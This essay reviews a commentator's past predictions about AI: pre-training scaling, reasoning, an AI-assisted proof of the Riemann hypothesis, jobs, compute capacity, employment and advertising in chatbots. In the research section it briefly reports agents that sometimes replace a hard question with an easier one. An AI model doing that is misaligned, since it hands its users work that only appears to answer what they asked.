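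He also wrote that gains from "pure scaling of pre-training seem to have stopped". This was a fair description of the products on sale at the time, since he could find several models of about GPT-4's quality and none that was dramatically better. But he noted that larger models were still getting better at predicting text, and that users weren't seeing much benefit. The way errors compound over many steps is one reason to doubt that the gains had stopped. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step gains less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, yet it can do tasks ten times as long. The benchmarks of 2024 mostly used short questions and would have missed much of that improvement. Whether pre-training had stalled or only seemed to is unresolved.

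Krishnan was too optimistic on one point. The strongest bearish argument, in his view, was that reinforcement learning only works where there is a clear right answer, as in mathematics and code, so reasoning models wouldn't improve much elsewhere. He rejected it because o1 seemed good at law, economics and medicine but not much better at coding. Coding has since become one of the areas where models are strongest. In the podcast interview, Krishnan said coding is easier to train because a program either runs or doesn't, which is the bears' own reasoning. Epoch AI also cautions that the speed-up it measured may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. The bearish argument was too strong, but it predicted the pattern of progress better than Krishnan's reply did.

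He doubted that the next generation would be "autonomous like cats" or as capable as Data, the android in *Star Trek*, though he added that this was unclear. If "next generation" means the models of early 2025, he was right, since their time horizon was about an hour. The comparison with cats is too vague to score.

### The Riemann hypothesis and other research

The sentence that has aged most noticeably is in the same essay, where Krishnan wrote that AI could now speed up science, though not in the "naive 'please prove the Riemann hypothesis' way". He expected models to analyse data, suggest hypotheses, debug a scientist's thinking and answer questions from the literature.

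The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below any given value can stray from a smooth estimate. It was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several different proof-checkers.

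A computer check doesn't show that the theorem in the code is the one people care about, as Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* on the day of the announcement. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library endorsed the code as a proof of the classical conjecture. Nobody has a readable version of the proof yet. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

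Krishnan's remark correctly described the models of December 2024. Taken literally, it may still be consistent with this proof, because Alpöge did more than type in a request. By his own account, he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But the remark's point was that scientists should expect help with everyday work, not with problems like this one, and that was out of date less than two years later.

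His more modest expectations have also held up, at least in his own experience. After his youngest son asked whether *Spinosaurus* was related to other animals with sails on their backs, Krishnan used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to combine fossil and climate databases and test whether unstable climates make ecosystems more alike. He told the Public Service Podcast that such work would once have taken a team several weeks or months. He also complained that agents avoid bold hypotheses and sometimes replace a hard question with an easier one.

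Models have done worse at other kinds of research. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, although the best models had improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on such hard-to-check tasks.

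Some answers are harder to judge than others, which may explain much of this. A computer can check a step of a proof immediately, so a model can try again thousands of times, but no program can check whether a new evaluation is useful. Krishnan wrote in 2024 that models weren't smart enough to make truly creative plans. The Riemann proof is a strong counterexample in mathematics, but the poor evaluation designs suggest he is still partly right about research that depends on judgment.

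### Patterns and the rules behind them

By *Epicycles all the way down*, in November 2025, Krishnan had dropped the idea that LLMs can't reason. When a reader at Strange Loop Canon thought he was claiming this, he replied that the essay explicitly says LLMs do reason. He objected that models mostly learn patterns and often miss the rule that generates them. He thought written reasoning helped but had the same flaw, because models learn the patterns of human reasoning without learning whatever produces it.

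The best evidence for Krishnan's view comes from an experiment close to his own metaphor. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues at Harvard and MIT trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, which it learned to predict well. But when they fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets and looked for the formula that best fitted its answers, they got nonsensical formulas that changed with the sample of solar systems, rather than Newton's law of gravity. A commenter in surprisetalk's Hacker News thread thought a similar example in Krishnan's essay was ordinary overfitting, which a penalty on complicated formulas would prevent. Such a penalty might simplify the formula, but it wouldn't explain why the network's answers pointed to different laws in different samples.

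Chess gives some support as well. In 2024 Krishnan listed high-level chess among the models' strengths. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, July 2026) discusses a benchmark on which frontier models played at barely novice level. They lost track of the board and sometimes made illegal moves, though they could presumably all recite the rules.

In the automaton experiment, transformers inferred outputs that the researchers had hidden from them. This is evidence on the other side, since it shows that a network can learn a rule and not just its visible results. The mathematical results are harder to interpret. Another commenter in the thread mentioned Erdős problem 1196, which experts had worked on for years and which LLMs had solved in several ways, apparently without human help. A model could not have copied that solution, or the Riemann proof, from its training data.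 But a model that has only partly learned the rules of proof can still produce a valid proof if it makes enough attempts and a checker rejects the invalid ones.

Krishnan was right that capable models would keep making silly mistakes. It is unresolved whether his explanation is correct, because a model can also make such mistakes with a rule it has learned. The models in the adding experiment could look up a number and add it, but they still got the total wrong within 15 turns.

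## Jobs, advertising and the economy

Krishnan thought models could do paid work without being reliable reasoners. In his April 2024 essay *What can LLMs never do?*, he described what the agent Devin had done for one user, asked whether such agents could spread to "a substantial percentage of jobs over the next several years", and answered, "I don't see why not". He expected this to happen job by job, through specialist models rather than one model for everything.

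In software, agents have spread much as he expected. Platformer reports that Replit, whose customers build software by describing what they want, has more than 50 million users. In 2026 Krishnan put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $45 billion and cited it as a sign of how lucrative coding had become.

Software developers are only one or two percent of US workers, though, and the evidence on other jobs is thinner. Krishnan said in the same 2026 interview that agents were still built mainly for coding, and that no lab had come up with a good design for people who don't code. His claim about the spread of agents was right for software but is unresolved for jobs in general, because the "several years" aren't over and he gave no number for "substantial".

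Krishnan was wrong about specialist models. The same few general models now write code, draft contracts and analyse spreadsheets. In the Public Service Podcast interview, he described the labs' approach as teaching one model everything and letting people use it for whatever they like. Specialisation has mostly gone into the scaffolding around the models, such as the databases an agent can search and the checks on its output. He partly anticipated this in the 2024 essay, where he wrote that much of the skill in building an agent lies in controlling what information reaches the model and in what order.

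### Forty million AI workers

In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Krishnan responded on Strange Loop Canon with an estimate of how many AI workers the world could run by 2030.

He started with electricity, using a forecast that US data centres would use 12% of the country's 4,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. If 40% of that went to AI, it would come to 192 terawatt-hours. An H100, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, draws about 500 watts, or 4.38 megawatt-hours over a year of continuous running, so the US could power about 44 million of them. He put the maximum for the world at 76 million, which also follows from a forecast of 96 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, with 40% for AI. He roughly halved that to allow for overheating and other practical limits, assumed that one chip could run one AGI, and ended up with 40 million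 workers.

He also saw that chips might run out before electricity, since Nvidia was aiming to make only 1.5 to 2 million of these units a year. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) suggests he was right to worry. It estimates that in March 2026 the world had the equivalent of about 6 million H200 chips, the successor to the H100, with 60% of them running models rather than training them. At 15 "digital employees" per eight-chip server, the chips running models could support about 6.8 million digital employees, while the available power could support 15.4 million.

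Getting from 6.8 million to 40 million by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 45% a year, which is fast but not absurd given what the industry is spending. The estimate is unresolved. It covers only capacity, and it depends on an AGI that fits on one chip and can do a person's job unaided.

Krishnan overstated what 40 million AIs would mean for the labour market. He reasoned that each would work three times as many hours as a person because it never sleeps, and he said the total would be equivalent to doubling a US labour pool of 168 million. But three times 40 million is the equivalent of 120 million workers, and the 40 million AIs were spread over the whole world.

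The essay is better on what would happen if AI couldn't fully replace people. In that case, Krishnan wrote, people and their decisions would remain the bottleneck, and AI would look like extremely successful productivity tools. He thought many jobs might have an "expiry date". A worker would do a task, record how it was done, test where the AI still failed, and move on once the AI had learned it. He expected such jobs to pay fairly well.

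He also considered using all that computing power on hard problems instead. If each attempt took a thousand times the effort and 1% succeeded, 40 million workers' worth of chips would produce 400 breakthroughs. He doubted that all of them would be on the level of the Riemann hypothesis, but he called a few such breakthroughs "inevitable". This prediction has held up much better than his remark about the Riemann hypothesis a month earlier.

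### Replaced jobs and new ones

Krishnan wrote his 2025 Freethink article partly in response to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had told Axios that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20%. Krishnan thought this sounded aggressive, but he also thought early studies of AI at work pointed in the same direction. In his own, milder scenario for 2030, entry-level white-collar employment would fall by 30% and US unemployment would peak in the high single digits. Incomes at the 90th percentile would rise by 15%, the median would stay flat, and the bottom quarter would lose ground.

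Krishnan expected new jobs because, he argued, people invent new things to make with an input when it becomes very cheap, as cheap electricity led to aluminium smelting and MRI scanners. He thought cheap thinking would do the same, and that people would also have to supply the models with data, steer them and judge their output, which he called "meta-work". His examples were people who curate made-up fraud cases for insurers, designers in Nairobi who sell sets of prompts, and historians who catch invented citations. He compared these jobs with the clumsy, over-specialised IT departments of 1965, which grew into a much larger industry.

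The argument holds only if demand grows faster than productivity. If AI lets one lawyer do the work of two and halves the price of advice, clients have to buy more than twice as much advice before the number of lawyers rises. On the podcast, Krishnan based his optimism on his time at McKinsey, where the answer a client got on the first day was equivalent to an entire study from the 1990s. Consultancies got more work as a result, and he expects the same for bankers and lawyers. That is a fair precedent for advice, because clients can always ask another question. It is less reassuring for work like payroll processing, which a company needs only once per employee per month however cheap it gets.

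Krishnan was right that meta-work jobs were "already visible" when he wrote, since companies such as Surge AI and Mercor were paying specialists to write and grade training examples. Whether there will be enough of these jobs is unresolved. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, predicts in an interview with Platformer that 100 times as many people will build software as do today, but this too is a forecast.

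Krishnan also seems to have changed his view of the new work of steering models. In 2025 he expected it to create whole new industries. In the 2026 interview he described lawyers who leave legal research to a model and spend their time judging which option usually works. In that example, steering the model is part of an existing job.

#### Adoption

The Freethink article called rapid adoption "close to inevitable" and said it would take one to five years. Krishnan based his case partly on the money going into AI, but the $148 billion he gave as Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was its revenue for twelve months. On the podcast in 2026, he said basically every large company reported using AI or at least playing around with it.

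Krishnan had already noticed that trying out a tool is very different from reorganising a company around it. In Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, written after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, he said that companies were facing the same inertia as in every earlier attempt to go digital, and that AI was "beginning to feel like regular IT". The inertia is plausible, but he gave no measure of it. His claim about rapid adoption is unresolved because he allowed up to five years and never said how much adoption would count.

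In the same article, Krishnan wrote that whole categories of jobs had already started to disappear. He didn't name any, so the claim is too vague to score.

#### Productivity

Krishnan expects an extra percentage point of productivity a year starting in 2027, so this forecast is unresolved. He said on the podcast that he expects gains because models can now process information for people, which should help them decide better, or at least faster. Fifty years of new technology had made people very good at moving information around, he said, but hadn't improved their decisions much.

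He was also more cautious than in 2025. He suspected that gains had begun in the digital sector but expected regulation, tariffs and consumers' preferences to slow them in the physical world. At some companies the amount of code has grown quickly. Replit, as Platformer notes, claimed that in six months its engineers had nearly tripled the amount of code each of them ships, with no loss of quality. But three times as much code doesn't necessarily produce three times the value, so his claim about the digital sector is plausible but unresolved.

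#### Employment

Unemployment hasn't risen as Amodei warned so far. *The New Engels' Pause* (2026) gives a US rate of 4.3% and an average near 5% for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Amodei's five-year period and Krishnan's scenario both run until 2030, so both are unresolved. In 2026 Krishnan said that if people have to babysit their agents, "we're not going to get to 10% unemployment anytime soon". That has held for the few months since.

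A national average can hide trouble among young workers, the subject of both forecasts. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, is probably still the best evidence on them. It uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, with workers of the same age in less exposed ones. After adjusting for shocks that hit whole firms, it found that employment in the exposed group had fallen by 13% relative to the others since late 2022. Employment among older workers in the same occupations was stable or growing.

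This is the pattern Krishnan's scenario would produce in its early years, though 13% in the most exposed occupations is far less than 30% across entry-level white-collar work. AI may not explain the whole decline, which began when models were still weak. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic. Abdelwahed (2026), in *Was 2025 Really the Worst Year To Graduate?*, concluded that graduates had faced a tough market but that earlier cohorts had had similar experiences. Krishnan's forecast looks right about the direction of the change, but the size remains unresolved.

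### Work as a videogame

*The future of work is playing a videogame*, from August 2025, makes a claim in its title that is too vague to score. Krishnan was more specific on the podcast, where he compared managing agents to playing StarCraft, a strategy game in which the player runs an economy and an army at the same time and has to keep checking that units have followed orders. He said the difference is that the game puts everything the player needs on one screen, while real work is scattered across Slack, WhatsApp and email. He also said he hadn't met many people who could successfully run ten agents at once on the same code for anything significant.

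Others find it easier. Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) quotes the software writer Gergely Orosz, who thought that handling several agents came very naturally to senior engineers because they already spent their days reviewing other people's work between interruptions. The two views are compatible if handling agents is mostly a management skill. They suggest that the work will suit experienced people first, which is bad news for the entry-level workers in the payroll data.

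In February 2026 Krishnan made two predictions that will be easier to check. He had about 20 agents of his own and expected to have 200 within a couple of years. He also said that what cost $1,000 a day would cost $1 a day in 2028. Prices would have to fall about tenfold a year until the end of 2028, the rate he had cited in his January 2025 essay. Both are unresolved.

Krishnan also predicted that agents would develop a medium of exchange, identities and verifiable records during 2026. Three months later, in *Homo Agenticus*, he wrote only that money "might still matter" for agents, and that they prefer doing everything themselves to trading. Some agents can now make purchases for their owners, but these are ordinary purchases made with human money. The deadline is only weeks away, but the prediction is too vague to score because it doesn't define what would count as an agent economy.

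### Advertising

On 28 July 2025, Krishnan published *Ads are inevitable in AI, and that's okay*, subtitled "Convergent evolution in LLMs will get us there". He presumably means that similar products under similar pressures end up with the same business model.

The prediction was fairly safe. Axios' *OpenAI looks at chatbot ads* (2024) had reported the previous December that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, was weighing ads and other AI companies were exploring them. There was also plenty of precedent, since Google and Netflix both sell ads despite their leaders' earlier criticism. The Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* recalls that Google's founders once wrote that ad-funded search engines would be biased against their users, and that Reed Hastings of Netflix called advertising "exploitation" in 2020. By September 2025, according to *If we use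 AI to make decisions for us* (2025), Google was showing a row of sponsored products above its search results and OpenAI was experimenting with product listings inside answers.

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States within weeks, for free users and for subscribers to Go, a new plan at $8 a month (quoted in Willison, 2026). The more expensive plans would have no ads. The tests were running by early February, and The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* describes the result as a fairly ordinary box marked "sponsored".

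*Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling". In *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook*, Olson (2026) attributes the company's change of course to financial pressure, since it had burned through about $8 billion in 2025. Olson also reports that Google was preparing ads for its own chatbot.

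Anthropic chose not to sell ads, and its Super Bowl commercials that February made fun of ads in AI. Krishnan's claim that ads were "inevitable" is unresolved if he meant that every AI company would sell them. The more natural reading is that ads would become a normal part of AI products. On that reading he was right, and it took a little over six months.

His explanation, convergence among the models, is more doubtful. The leading models have become quite similar, as he said on the podcast, but the companies earn money differently. ChatGPT has around a billion weekly users, most of whom pay nothing, while Anthropic's revenue has grown from coding, which customers pay a lot for. A company's need for advertising seems to depend more on who its users are than on how its model works.

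"That's okay" is a judgement rather than a forecast, and not everyone shares it. In *Advertising Will Change AI*, dfewer argues that advertisers become a second group of customers with more money than the users, so developers gradually shift from improving the tool for its users to shaping those users for advertisers. A labelled ad under an answer does little harm of this kind. The worry is that advertising will influence the answer itself, which could be tested by checking whether ChatGPT's ordinary recommendations start to favour the companies that advertise on it.
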